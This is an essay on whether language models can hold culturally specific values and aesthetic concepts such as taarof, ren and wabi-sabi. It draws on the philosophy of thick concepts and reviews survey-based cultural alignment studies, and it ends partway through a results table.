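# Can language models hold culturally specific values and aesthetic concepts?

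## What it would mean for a model to hold a culture's concept

A culturally specific concept is a value, virtue or aesthetic idea that people learn to use correctly by taking part in a particular culture, and that has no exact equivalent elsewhere. An example is taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness. Large language models can usually define such concepts. It is less clear whether they can apply them in concrete situations, and even less clear whether anything a model does amounts to holding a concept as a person holds a value.

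At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver says, "Be my guest this time." *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark for taarof, points out that a foreigner might thank him warmly and accept, whereas an Iranian would take the offer as ritual and insist on paying. Suppose a language model plays the passenger. When asked beforehand, it explains taarof well, including the offers that nobody is meant to accept, but during the ride it thanks the driver and accepts. The model seems to have some idea of what taarof is without having mastered the concept.

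### Five concepts

Taarof and four other concepts will recur as examples. Most of them are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, as "tactful" and "garish" do.

Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Taʿārof* defines taarof as a broad set of behaviours that mark differences in social status, from the choice of verbs and pronouns to who goes first through a door. People elevate others and lower themselves, and they make lavish offers and refuse the ones they receive. It is often hard to tell a genuine offer from a ritual one.

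Ren is the central virtue of Confucian ethics, and translators have rendered it as "benevolence", "goodness", "humanity" and "being authoritative". The encyclopedia article *Humanism* traces the difficulty of translating it to Confucius, who used the word both for a particular virtue, loving one's fellow men, and for ethical quality in general.

Wabi-sabi joins two Japanese ideas that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Japanese Aesthetics* treats separately. Wabi is subdued, austere beauty, and sabi is the patina of things that have aged well, with an undertone of solitude. Wabi developed most fully in the tea ceremony, where the master Sen no Rikyū (1522–1591) replaced costly Chinese porcelain with rough local bowls.

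Yijing is a Chinese term for the imaginary world that a painting, poem or garden evokes in the beholder's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics in Chinese Philosophy*, the scholar-painters who wrote China's art theory prized sketches and unfinished strokes above polished work because they leave room for the imagination.

Rasa, Sanskrit for "taste" or "juice", is the emotional flavour, such as the heroic or the pathetic, that a play or poem produces in a receptive audience. Indian theorists from the *Nāṭyaśāstra*, an ancient treatise on drama, onward distinguish savouring an emotion from simply having it, so in their view a spectator who relishes the sorrow of a play is not grieving.

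### Grades of command

A person or a model can have more or less command of such a concept. The taxi ride can illustrate five distinct grades.

1. Defining. The model can explain what taarof is and give textbook examples.
2. Recognising. Given an account of the ride, the model can tell that the driver's offer is probably ritual. It can also tell where taarof would be out of place, as when an employee offers the chief executive a traditional drink from the employee's own culture, and a refusal would seem disrespectful.
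3. Applying on request. A user writes "answer the driver as a polite Iranian would", and the model insists on paying.
4. Applying unasked. A traveller mentions that her driver in Tehran has waved away the fare, and asks only for the Persian for "thank you". The model supplies the phrase and adds that the driver probably expects her to pay.
5. Being guided against a pull. The same traveller says that she is short of cash and delighted by the free ride, and she wants an answer of one line. The model still finds a way to warn her.

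The application gap is the difference between how well a model states a concept and how well it uses the concept in a concrete case. The model that accepted the free ride is a simple example.

There is no sharp line between applying a concept on request and applying it unasked. A prompt can name taarof, mention only Iran, or just be written in Persian. Each of these is a cultural cue, meaning anything in a prompt that signals a culture, and a model may respond to strong cues but miss weak ones. Applying a concept unasked also requires recognizing where it doesn't belong, so a model that refused every compliment from a user in Oslo would be misusing taarof.

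People also don't learn the things on this list in the order given. Gohari Sadr and colleagues note that Persian speakers learn taarof through years of immersion and social feedback, with little formal instruction. A child in Shiraz may refuse the first sweet long before she can explain why. A model could easily learn in the opposite order, defining the concept fluently early on but learning to use it late or never. This is one reason to be careful about treating definitions as evidence. A subtle account of taarof from an adult who grew up outside Iran suggests that the person has spent some time among Iranians, but the same account from a model may suggest only that its training text contained subtle accounts.

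### Which grades count as holding

Here, "holding a value" means being guided by it across varied cases, including cases where nobody names it. For example, people say a man values generosity when he gives in different kinds of situations without being reminded, and they become more confident of it when giving requires a sacrifice. It isn't enough that he can define generosity, pick out generous acts in a story, or give when told to. In the terms above, holding a value begins with applying it unasked, and the test is whether it guides him against a pull.

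A person can be guided by a value without obeying it in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* discusses an example from the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings. The Governor of She tells Confucius about a man known as Straight Body, who reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that the upright people of his own country behave differently, and that father and son cover for each other. Both speakers value uprightness, but they disagree about what it asks of a son whose father is the thief, and a one-line definition of the virtue would hardly have told an observer which view either would take. Someone who sets a value aside in a hard case can therefore still hold it, provided that it weighed in the decision and was set aside for reasons that other holders of the value would recognise.

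People may also be guided by a concept without endorsing it. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, young Iranians despair of taarof and complain about it, but still practise it. Taarof guides them in the sense just defined, though many people would hesitate to say that these young Iranians value it. We can distinguish guidance from endorsement in a person by asking them, and by watching what they do when free of social pressure. This is harder with a model, because training shapes both what it does and what it says about its values.

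A model also faces different pressures from a person. It has no fare to save, but its user may want a particular answer, or may have given an instruction about length or tone that leaves no room for the relevant point. Training may also have given it a habit of taking people at their word. These pressures are common and easy to build into a test.

### Aesthetic concepts

A virtue or a rule of etiquette shows in conduct, whereas an aesthetic concept shows first in what someone notices and how they judge it. The *Nampōroku*, a record of Rikyū's sayings dated 1690, complains about people who dislike a tea utensil when it is even slightly damaged, and attributes this to a lack of comprehension. Such people might have defined wabi perfectly well, but they could not see why a well-repaired cracked bowl might be better than an intact one.

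The five grades carry over with this change. Recognising wabi-sabi includes telling it from carelessness, which many people who know the slogan fail to do. ScreenHub's *Wabi-sabi or sloppy?* describes makers who sell slightly wonky handcrafts under the name, and the excuse that a lopsided cake has wabi-sabi. A model would be applying the concept unasked if, for instance, it was helping to furnish a small tea room and advised against a matching set of flawless porcelain, though the user had mentioned no aesthetic. The opposing pull might come from price, or from a caption that praises the porcelain.

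However, conduct and perception overlap. The *Zencharoku*, a tea text of 1828, describes wabi as a state in which a person in straitened circumstances does not think of hardship, which makes it an attitude to life as much as a taste in tea bowls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chinese critics considered an artist's morality when they ranked painters and calligraphers. Taarof is a form of conduct, but it depends on a learned ability to tell whether an offer is sincere.

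Yijing and rasa pose a further difficulty because both, by definition, occur in a beholder. A model can name the rasa that a scene should evoke in an audience, perhaps more reliably than most people can. Tests of its output can show whether its judgements match those of practised beholders, including judgements about works that no critic has yet described, but they cannot settle whether the model could savour a rasa, because that is a question about experience.

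### How a model comes by cultural material

A language model acquires most of its cultural material in pretraining. The developer has the model read a very large body of text, mostly web pages and books, and predict each word or word fragment from those before it. Each error slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model picks up whatever regularities help with prediction, and nobody sets out to teach it taarof.

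The kind of text a model trains on therefore matters. A travel guide explains taarof to outsiders, so a model that learns to predict such pages learns to define it. Characters in a Persian novel or film script practise taarof without naming it, and predicting their next line requires something closer to using it. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) connect this to a distinction from anthropology in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, a survey of the field. A thin description gives an outsider's view of what people of some type believe or do, while a thick description adds the people's own explanations of the context and the behaviour. They argue that digital text rarely captures thick description in full, and that cultures with little presence online are more likely to appear there in thin descriptions by outsiders. If they are right, we should expect pretraining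 to leave an application gap for such cultures, though this is an argument about the data, not a measurement of any model.

After pretraining, a model will continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then train it towards the character of an assistant by showing it example conversations and reinforcing the kinds of answer that human raters or another model prefer, often guided by a written description of the character they want. This training gives the model its usual manner and some stable habits, and it also passes on the raters' own ideas of politeness. For example, a rater told to favour clear and direct answers is unlikely to reward a reply that politely declines a cup of tea twice before accepting it.

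The prompt comes last. It is all the text the model receives in use: the operator's standing instructions, the user's message and the conversation so far. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, but it can call up material from training, for example by setting a scene in Isfahan, and supply new material, such as a definition of taarof with a few worked examples.

Because prompts have this effect, a model's default behaviour, which is what it does when the prompt neither names nor requests a culture, must be distinguished from its portrayal of a culture on request. A model that answers as a courteous Iranian when told to has shown that it can apply the concept, but its default behaviour may show no trace of it. Adilazuarda and colleagues also point out that a model with a biased default may still be able to give a culturally informed answer under a better prompt. A claim that a model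 holds a value is therefore mainly about its default behaviour, though portrayal can be enough to support a claim about ability.

### Whose concept

Any test of these abilities needs a standard of correct use, so researchers must decide whose use counts. The word "culture" gives little help with that decision, because studies often leave it undefined. Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined the term. The datasets used stand-ins instead. Of 90 papers, 37 used a geographical region, 35 a language and 17 both. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, found that the same two stand-ins were dominant across 105 benchmarks. ("Cultural alignment" is research that measures or increases the match between a model's outputs and the values, norms or expectations of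 a cultural group.) Some researchers do define culture. Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025), for example, start *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* from definitions used in anthropology and psychology.

The stand-ins are practical because researchers can recruit people from a country or collect text in a language, but not from a culture in the abstract. However, they match cultures only loosely. Kurds, Baluchis and Azari Turks in Iran practise taarof in their own languages, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica, though perhaps without the elaborate Persian vocabulary for it. Persian is also a language of Afghanistan and Tajikistan. So "Iran" includes people whom "Persian speaker" excludes, and vice versa. Each person also belongs to several groups at once, by profession, religion, class and region, and which of them matters depends on the situation.

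Members of a culture also disagree among themselves, sometimes about the concept in question. Rikyū taught austerity while Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the ruler he served, built a golden tea room. Both men were central to the tea culture of their time, so anyone building a test with "sixteenth-century Japan" as its standard would have to choose between them. Most current benchmarks favour the majority. Wu and colleagues found that 97.1% of the datasets cover only the majority's view. On these benchmarks, a model can lose marks for an answer that many Iranians would accept, and can gain marks by attributing the majority's view to every Iranian, which is closer to stereotyping than to command of the concept.

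### What each kind of evidence can reach

Different kinds of evidence on models bear on different grades of command. Philosophical arguments address whether knowing a definition could ever be enough for holding a concept, but provide no measurements. Value questionnaires give a model standard surveys of human values, such as the World Values Survey. They collect statements about values, so on their own they test only defining. Controlled experiments can pair a question about a concept with a task that requires it, which tests recognising and applying on request and allows the application gap to be measured directly.

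Role-played situations test a little more when the scenario names a country and leaves the model to supply the norm. Studies of art criticism and verbal style mostly test whether a model can recognise a concept and apply it when asked, though with criticism researchers can examine the critic's reasons as well as the verdict. To test whether a model applies a concept unasked, researchers have to look at its default behaviour in conversations where nobody has asked for a particular culture.

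The remaining grade, in which the concept guides the model against a pull toward a different response, can only be tested in cases that contain such a pull, and most tests have none. Researchers can also train a model further or alter its internal activity while it runs, then see whether its behaviour changes across many different situations or only in those that resemble the training examples. A broad change would be some evidence that one underlying disposition was guiding the behaviour, while a narrow change would suggest a collection of learned replies.

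## Philosophical arguments on whether a definition is enough

John McDowell, writing about virtues, and Frank Sibley, writing about words such as "graceful", both argued that a person could never learn to use such concepts correctly just from a definition in terms that describe without evaluating. Their arguments apply only partly to language models, because a model learns from much more than definitions.

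### Thick concepts

Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* (revised by Pekka Väyrynen in January 2025) contrasts thick concepts with thin ones such as good, bad, right and wrong. Someone who calls an act bad evaluates it but barely describes it, while someone who calls it selfish also says that the agent put herself ahead of others. Williams described thick concepts as world-guided, because the facts determine whether they apply, and action-guiding, because they often give someone a reason to act. For example, if the driver's offer is taarof, the passenger has a reason to refuse it.

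Williams seems to have taken the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. For Ryle, a thick description of an act includes the agent's intentions and purposes. Geertz was interested in what such details mean in a particular culture, and Adilazuarda and colleagues apply his idea of thick description to training text. A camera in the taxi would record the driver waving away a banknote, and the recording could be the same whether or not he meant to refuse it. To tell which act he performed, an observer has to know what the gesture means among Iranians.

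This requirement is separate from skill in evaluating, since a passenger has to recognise a ritual offer before she can judge how to refuse it graciously. It also complicates testing a model, because a prompt is already a description whose writer has decided what to include. If the prompt says that the driver made a polite offer he did not mean, the writer has done the interpreting, and the model's answer is little evidence of whether it could have done so itself.

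### A definition that might be enough

"Rude" may be the best example of a thick concept with an adequate definition. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must, to be consistent, accept that it is rude. If she is right, a learner could use "rude" correctly by checking whether an act offends in this way.

The usual objection, which goes back to R. M. Hare, is that the same form of argument would take us from "this is an overt sexual display" to "this is lewd", and so to a condemnation, even though plenty of people accept the description and see nothing to condemn. Foot had a possible answer. Something may be lewd even if people refuse to call it that, just as someone who insists on saying "dried plum" is still eating a prune.

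Philosophers haven't settled this dispute, but even if Foot's definition is correct, a learner must still find out what counts as disrespect, which is most of what there is to learn about rudeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that how offensive a remark must be to count as rude may vary with context. What indicates a lack of respect also varies between cultures. In Tehran, walking off after a driver says "be my guest" once might seem disrespectful, while elsewhere it might be disrespectful to argue with the driver over a gift.

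### McDowell's outsider

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell attacked the theory that people who use a value concept do two separable things, noticing a neutral feature of the world and reacting to it with an attitude. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, illustrates the theory with an example from Allan Gibbard. An invented tribe, the Kumi, call an act "gopa" when someone kills a member of another group in the face of danger, and they glory in such acts. On this theory, an anthropologist who felt only horror at gopa acts could still learn to identify them by looking for the killing, the victim's group and the danger.

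McDowell denied that real virtue concepts work like this. His argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a value concept can be split into an attitude and a neutral description that covers exactly the same cases. Then someone could learn which cases the concept covers without understanding the point of the attitude.
2. Nobody could learn this without understanding the point.
3. So the concept cannot be split in this way.

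Learning which cases a concept covers, in this sense, requires applying the word correctly to new cases and recognising one's own mistakes. In support of the second premise, McDowell imagined a fairly close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who doesn't see why its members admire what they admire. She could memorise every act they have praised and still not know whether they would praise a new one.

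Croom uses courage to show how neutral definitions fail. Suppose the outsider defines it as strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who slaps the crying babies in a hospital so that he can read in peace satisfies the definition, but nobody would call him courageous. She could add that the determination must be of an appropriate kind, but then she needs to know what insiders find appropriate, and the definition was supposed to work without that knowledge. Definitions of taarof have the same problem. The rule "refuse the first offer" works for a taxi passenger, but it fails for a chief executive whose employee offers a traditional drink. We can add "unless a refusal would seem disrespectful", but a learner who can tell when a refusal would seem disrespectful already understands a good deal of taarof.

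However, the cases might share some neutral feature that nobody has noticed yet. Water, for example, turned out to be H2O, which no one could have learned from the meaning of the word. If the cases of a thick concept shared such a feature, an outsider might discover it by observation, and the second premise would be false. The argument therefore depends on the stronger thesis, which philosophers call shapelessness, that no neutral feature unites the cases, not even an undiscovered one. This thesis matters most for language models because training picks up many regularities that no one could put into words.

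McDowell also drew support from Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules. In Croom's version, a child called Jones has solved many additions correctly, all with numbers below 57. His answers fit the ordinary rule for addition, but they also fit a rule that gives the usual sum below 57 and the answer 7 everywhere else. When a teacher asks him for 67 plus 92, he may say 7 and insist that he is carrying on as before. More examples cannot exclude every such rule, and telling him to continue in the same way helps only if he already knows what counts as the same. According to Croom, children continue in the ordinary way because they are trained extensively in a shared practice and share basic needs, purposes and reactions with the people who train them.

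If this argument is right and no human learner has an inner copy of the rule that fixes every future answer, then a model can't be faulted for lacking one. But the argument also weakens the evidence from a good test score. When a child in Shiraz handles ten offers correctly, we expect her to handle the eleventh, because she has so much in common with the people who taught her. A model that gave the same ten answers might continue as she would, or in a way that would never occur to an Iranian.

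Critics have pointed out that McDowell's argument refutes fewer theories than many of its supporters thought. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains, it refutes only those on which a neutral description covers exactly the same cases as the concept. A philosopher can separate description from evaluation and still hold that the evaluation helps determine which cases the concept covers. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes how Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka did this for courage in 2009. They say, roughly, that a courageous act is good because the agent accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm. An outsider who doesn't know what the community counts as a good will misapply this definition, but she can find out. If Elstein and Hurka are right, she lacks knowledge of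 what other people value, perhaps a great deal of it, and a model could in principle learn much of it from text.

The second premise also rests largely on intuition. Many philosophers find it implausible that an outsider with no feeling for a concept's point could learn to apply it, but they had no such outsider to test. A language model may be the nearest thing to one. If a model with no values of its own applied the concept of taarof correctly to new cases, philosophers would agree that it could apply the concept but might disagree about why. One might conclude that the cases share a neutral pattern, and that shapelessness is therefore false. A defender of McDowell could reply that the model had learned evaluative similarities from the people who wrote its training text.

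### Williams's observer

Williams supported McDowell's argument but required fairly little of the outsider. An anthropologist who wants to predict how a community will use the word "chaste" must "grasp imaginatively" the evaluative point of the word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean that she must imagine accepting the point, at least to anticipate what members will say, but doesn't have to actually accept it. For example, after a year in Isfahan she might see offers as her hosts see them and respond as they would, but still accept a biscuit the first time it is offered when she is back home in Oslo.

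A person can understand a concept and apply it well without holding the value it expresses. By the same reasoning, a model with no Confucian values might still play a Confucian official convincingly.

It is less clear whether anything a model does counts as imagining. The anthropologist has values of her own, so she knows what it is to admire something and can imagine admiring things she doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an outsider who could not accept the point of "morally good" even in imagination, and considers such a person very strange but not impossible. A model may be an outsider of this kind. But Williams introduced imagination to explain how an observer anticipates other people's use of a word. If a model anticipated it as well as the anthropologist does, a critic who denied that the model imagines would have to explain what imagination adds.

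Williams also argued that people can lose a concept by reflecting on it. He described a "hypertraditional" society whose members use only thick concepts and never ask whether their way of life is good. Once they do ask, he thought, their reflection tends to unsettle or replace the old concepts. Väyrynen doubts that people lose the concept, since they may keep it and give it a new purpose, or stop using it. The young Iranians who complain about taarof but still practise it seem to have kept the concept. Even so, Williams's argument is a reason not to treat fluent commentary as a sign that the commentator holds the value. People often want an assistant to explain a custom from outside, and a detached observer can do this very well.

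### Sibley on taste

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, made a similar claim about terms such as "delicate", "graceful", "serene" and "garish". He held that applying them takes taste, meaning an ability to notice things rather than a personal liking. He accepted that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features, so that a vase might be delicate because of its pale colour and the curve of its neck, but he denied that any set of such features guarantees the quality.

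He reached this view by comparing aesthetic terms with other kinds of concept. Anything with four equal sides and four right angles is a square. "Intelligent" has no such formula, but some features, such as being good at chess, can only count in favour of calling someone intelligent, and nobody can deny that a person with enough of them is intelligent. "Delicate" doesn't follow even this looser kind of rule. Pale colours, slimness and gentle curves are typical of delicate things, but they are equally typical of insipid and anaemic ones. Similarly, a regular metre may make one poem powerful and another monotonous, and a colour that improves one picture may spoil another.

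Sibley allowed that a description can rule out an aesthetic term. A painting of only one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground cannot be garish. A definition of wabi would probably work the same way. It might list roughness, irregular shape, muted colour and signs of age, which would help to exclude a flawless bowl covered in gold leaf. But a bowl that Rikyū would have treasured and one that he would have thrown out could both fit the list, so somebody would have to look at them to tell them apart.

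Sibley then imagined a man who has no taste and wants to hide it. The man works out rules of thumb by close observation and often says the right thing. Sibley thought the man still hadn't begun to see what delicacy is, for three reasons. A slight change in an object can make his rules fail without warning. Other people can easily fool him by calling something delicate when it isn't and giving a false explanation. And he has no more reason to choose delicate things for himself than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places. Each of these suggests a better test for a model than asking it for a definition.

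According to Sibley, complexity isn't what stops us from stating conditions for "delicate". We still couldn't state them if we replaced our few words for colours and curves with vast numbers of samples. His claim is about stating conditions, and he didn't discuss whether a system that learns from vast numbers of samples could extract something useful from them without being able to state it.

### Objections to Sibley

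Kulka's *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* sets out Eddy Zemach's argument that a person without taste could still apply aesthetic terms correctly. A snob who can't see a line as delicate may still tell from other cues that it is delicate, just as a colour-blind physicist can sort red objects from green by measuring wavelengths. Zemach added that people draw aesthetic conclusions from neutral descriptions every day. When a friend tells us what happens in a film, we conclude, usually rightly, that it is dramatic. A musical score contains mostly non-aesthetic information, yet it gives a good idea of the music's character.

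Kulka rejects the comparison with the physicist. A law connects colour and wavelength, whereas a Bellini canal scene, a Jawlensky portrait and a Braque still life are all well balanced and have nothing else in common. He agrees that a complete score, or a record of the colour at every point of a painting, determines the work's aesthetic qualities, but only because it fully specifies that one work. A nearly complete record may not be enough. If someone altered just the eyes and mouth of the *Mona Lisa*, over 99% of the record would stay the same, but the air of mystery would be gone.

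Kulka concedes the everyday cases and narrows Sibley's thesis accordingly. Words for a style or a general character can follow from a neutral description, as when a tall building with pointed arches, ribbed vaults and flying buttresses is called Gothic. Words of blame often can too, since a play that repeats its first three minutes for two hours is surely boring. Kulka holds that only words of aesthetic praise do not follow from such a description. If there were rules for "exquisitely balanced", he argues, someone could publish a manual for producing masterpieces, and no such manual exists.

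This is a good argument against rules that a person could write down and follow, but it is weaker against the patterns a model learns in training, which are too intricate to write down. Kulka's distinction is still useful because some culturally specific concepts, such as wabi-sabi, both name a style and express praise. If he is right, a model should recognise the style fairly easily but have more trouble telling a successful bowl from the many that merely share its style.

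### Learning from use

A language model has more to learn from than McDowell's outsider, who has only a neutral description. Its training text contains both the things insiders evaluate and their evaluations of them. For example, people in it refuse offers, apologise for having accepted too soon, and praise one tea bowl but sneer at another. People don't seem to learn these concepts from definitions either. Croom describes learners who acquire a knack through long training in a communal practice, and Sibley held that we learn aesthetic terms from examples. If people can acquire a concept that has no defining rule, the lack of a rule can't by itself prevent a model from acquiring it.

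I think this reply succeeds against the simplest version of the worry, but it is stronger for some concepts than for others. A model's training data contains millions of sentences that use "polite", but probably far fewer that use "yijing". If Adilazuarda and colleagues are right about digital text, outsiders may have written a large share of the sentences that use "yijing".

Critics can also reply that the uses of a word in text leave out much of what a human learner gets, beginning with perception. Sibley described adults who draw a child's attention to roses and autumn woods, and a child who skips or claps to music before anyone explains it. The adults attach words to responses that the child already has. Art critics similarly try to help other adults see what is in front of them by pointing to a detail, trying one metaphor after another, or sweeping an arm through the air. A model trained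 only on text receives the art critic's words without the picture. Models that also take images receive more, though they may have nothing like the child's delight. The lack of perception should matter a good deal for wabi-sabi and less for taarof, much of which consists of words.

Models are also corrected differently from people. Wittgenstein observed that thinking one is following a rule is not the same as following it, and Croom takes the standard to lie in a shared practice. A child in Shiraz who takes the sweet too early gets a disapproving look from her mother. Pretraining rewards a model as much for predicting a character's blunder as for predicting her tact, and the raters who later correct the model's conduct may know nothing of taarof. The model therefore mostly lacks correction on taarof from people skilled in it. Developers could supply this, so the lack reflects current training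 rather than a limit on what models could learn.

A final objection is that a model has nothing at stake, whereas a passenger who takes the free ride may feel ashamed afterwards and the driver loses his fare. This seems to count mainly against holding a value, since Williams's anthropologist can still apply the concept of taarof once she is home and has little at stake in it. Even against holding a value, the objection isn't decisive, because being guided by a value doesn't require that failure hurt. Anyone who requires this is asking for more than guidance, and probably for something that no test of behaviour could establish.

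### Performance and competence

Sibley's man without taste often gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. The same can happen with virtues and etiquette, where moral performance differs from moral competence. Performance is producing responses that practised people would accept, while competence also requires producing them because of the considerations that make them right. Suppose one passenger insists on paying because he recognises a ritual offer, and another because he always insists on paying in taxis. They perform equally well until they take a ride that they have already paid for through an app, when the second passenger still presses money on the driver.

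Even a hundred correct answers won't show how these passengers differ if every test case is an ordinary unpaid ride. Researchers need pairs of cases that differ in one detail. The answer should change if the detail ought to matter, such as whether the passenger has already paid, and stay the same if it ought not to, such as the make of the car. Asking for reasons is less helpful with a model than with a person, because the model was trained on many good reasons and may give one that played no part in its answer.

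A person can apply a value competently without holding it. The anthropologist in Isfahan refuses offers because she can tell that they are ritual, but taarof is not one of her values.

### Three views of what a model has

Sceptics hold that a model only reproduces talk. Williams said that the world guides the use of thick concepts, and on the sceptical view a model's words are guided only by other words. People have written at length about ren and wabi, so a model that imitates this writing well will produce excellent definitions and subtle distinctions whether or not it grasps the concepts. This also explains how a model could define taarof and then accept the free ride, since a request for a definition and an offer of a ride prompt different kinds of text. Sceptics have more trouble explaining a model's success in situations that resemble nothing in the training text. They can reply that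 these situations do resemble the text, but only loosely. The looser the resemblance, however, the more "reproducing talk" looks like an ability.

On an opposing view, grasping a concept is just using it correctly in new cases. The best support for this view is the argument about rules. We credit Jones with addition because of what he does with numbers, and nobody has found an inner item that contains all the sums in advance. If a model handled taarof as well as practised Iranians do, anyone who denied that it grasped the concept would have to name something else it lacks. But it is hard to decide how much "use" includes. Croom, following Wittgenstein, ties correctness to a community of people who do things together for shared purposes, and answering questions about taarof is a very small part of what Iranians do with it. If use also includes making offers, choosing, and noticing taarof without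 being asked about it, then this view sets a high standard, and grasping a value looks much like holding it.

A model may also be able to voice many outlooks without having a stable one of its own. Its training text includes writing by Confucians and by people who despised them, and a model that predicts both must be able to continue in either voice. Such a model would resemble Williams's anthropologist, but without an outlook of its own. This view fits a model that portrays a culture skilfully on request but shows no trace of it by default. The main evidence against it is that assistant training gives models fairly steady habits of tone and judgement. These habits may amount to an outlook, which would raise the question of whose outlook it is.

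### What experiments could check

If a model only repeats what people say about a concept, it should do worse as situations differ more from published examples, even when people experienced with the concept find the new situations no harder. Guides to Iran are likely to mention a taxi driver offering a free ride, and less likely to mention two neighbours who each urge the other to take the last parking space. The model should also miss small changes that reverse the right answer, and accept a false explanation of why a dull bowl has wabi. It should define concepts much better than it applies them, an application gap that some researchers call potemkin understanding.

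If grasping a concept is just using it correctly, then once a model has matched practised users across a wide range of new cases and caught its own mistakes, no further test should reveal anything missing. This view doesn't predict how well any given model will do. A model that passed all of these tests and then, like Jones with his 7, failed in a way that no practised person would, would be awkward for the view.

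If a model can speak in many voices but has no outlook of its own, its answers about the same offer should change a great deal with the country or the language of the prompt, and they should all be about equally fluent. A value should guide the model only while something in the prompt evokes it, and the model should quickly give it up when the user wants a different answer. A model that still warned the short-of-cash traveller about her driver, in several languages and despite her delight, would be hard to explain on this view.

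The arguments about perception and praise can be tested. If they are right, models should have a larger application gap for wabi-sabi than for taarof, and showing them the object should narrow that gap. Researchers could also ask experienced tea practitioners to rank a set of wabi-style bowls, then compare a model's ranking with theirs. If the model can tell these bowls from fine porcelain every time but ranks them no better than chance, it has learned to recognise the style but not to judge it.

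## Value questionnaires given to models

The most common method in research on cultural alignment is much simpler than these tests. Researchers ask a model questions from an established survey and compare its answers with people's answers. For example, they tell the model to answer as an Egyptian, or translate the questions into Arabic, and compare its answers with Egyptians' answers. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) found more than 20 studies from 2023 and 2024 that used multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey or Geert Hofstede's questionnaire in this way.

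### The two surveys

The World Values Survey began in 1981, and its teams interview people around the world in waves of about five years. The latest completed wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and had 294 questions, for example on how important religion is in the respondent's life and whether abortion can be justified. The results for each country are public. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the questions to place countries on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression.

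Hofstede's Values Survey Module grew out of a survey of employees at a large international company. Its 24 questions, each with a five-point answer scale, produce scores on six dimensions, including individualism, power distance (roughly, how far people accept inequalities of power) and uncertainty avoidance. Each score is calculated from the average answers to four questions, using a formula of the form a(Q1 − Q2) + b(Q3 − Q4) + C, where a and b are fixed weights and C is a constant.

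These scores describe populations, and Hofstede's manual requires at least 20 respondents. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) met this requirement by having each model complete the questionnaire 20 times for every combination of language and cultural prompt. Twenty runs of one model are an unusual population, because they differ only through chance in how the model picks its words. The researchers also changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel" so that the models would reply, which turns a question about the respondent's own feelings into one about other people's.

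Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, used both surveys. In one of their prompts, the model must answer the question "How important is moderation: having few desires?" from the perspective of an American, using a number from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance) and giving no explanation. When the prompts did not request a human perspective, the models switched between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important in its life and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI does not need it.

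### Measuring the match

Researchers then need to measure how closely the model's answers match a country's. One measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares choosing each option. It ranges from 0 for identical answers to 1 for no overlap. In an invented example, 40% of a country's people choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth, while a model always chooses the first. The differences are 60, 30, 20 and 10 percentage points, so the distance is 0.6.

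On this question, a model that always gives the same answer would be at a distance of at least 0.6 from the country's population. Most people in the country would be farther away than that. The average distance for the population is 0.7, and someone who chooses the fourth option is at 0.9.

Total variation ignores the order of the options, which matters if they run from "very important" to "not at all important". The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by measuring how far, on average, answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. On a scale of length 1, a model that always picks the first option has a distance of 0.33, and one that always picks the second has a distance of 0.27. Total variation reverses the ranking, with distances of 0.6 and 0.7, so the choice of measure can decide which model looks better.

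Averaging over countries can also hide a model's failure to adjust its answers to the country. Suppose one country scores 20 on a scale of 100 and another scores 80. A model that answers 50 for both matches neither, but its average distance is a moderate 30 points. A model that answers 20 for both has the same average distance, although it is exactly right about the first country and 60 points off on the second.

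Correlations can reveal this because they measure whether a model's answers rise and fall from country to country as people's do. But they don't measure how close the two sets of answers are. A model that scored a dozen very different countries between 48 and 52, in the right order and with the right relative spacing, would have a perfect correlation and still be far from most of the countries' real scores.

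### Language and nationality

In an early study that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté summarise, Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five GPT models ten questions from the World Values Survey. When the prompt named no country, the answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Naming a country often brought the answers closer to that country's, particularly with the newer models, but sometimes moved them further away.

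Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on 63 items in 11 languages, and collected 332,640 answers. For each item or dimension, they correlated the models' answers with people's answers across countries. The average correlations were as follows:

| Prompt | Hofstede dimensions | World Values Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| In the country's language, answering as "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
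| In the country's language, answering as a person of that nationality | 0.28 | 0.38 |
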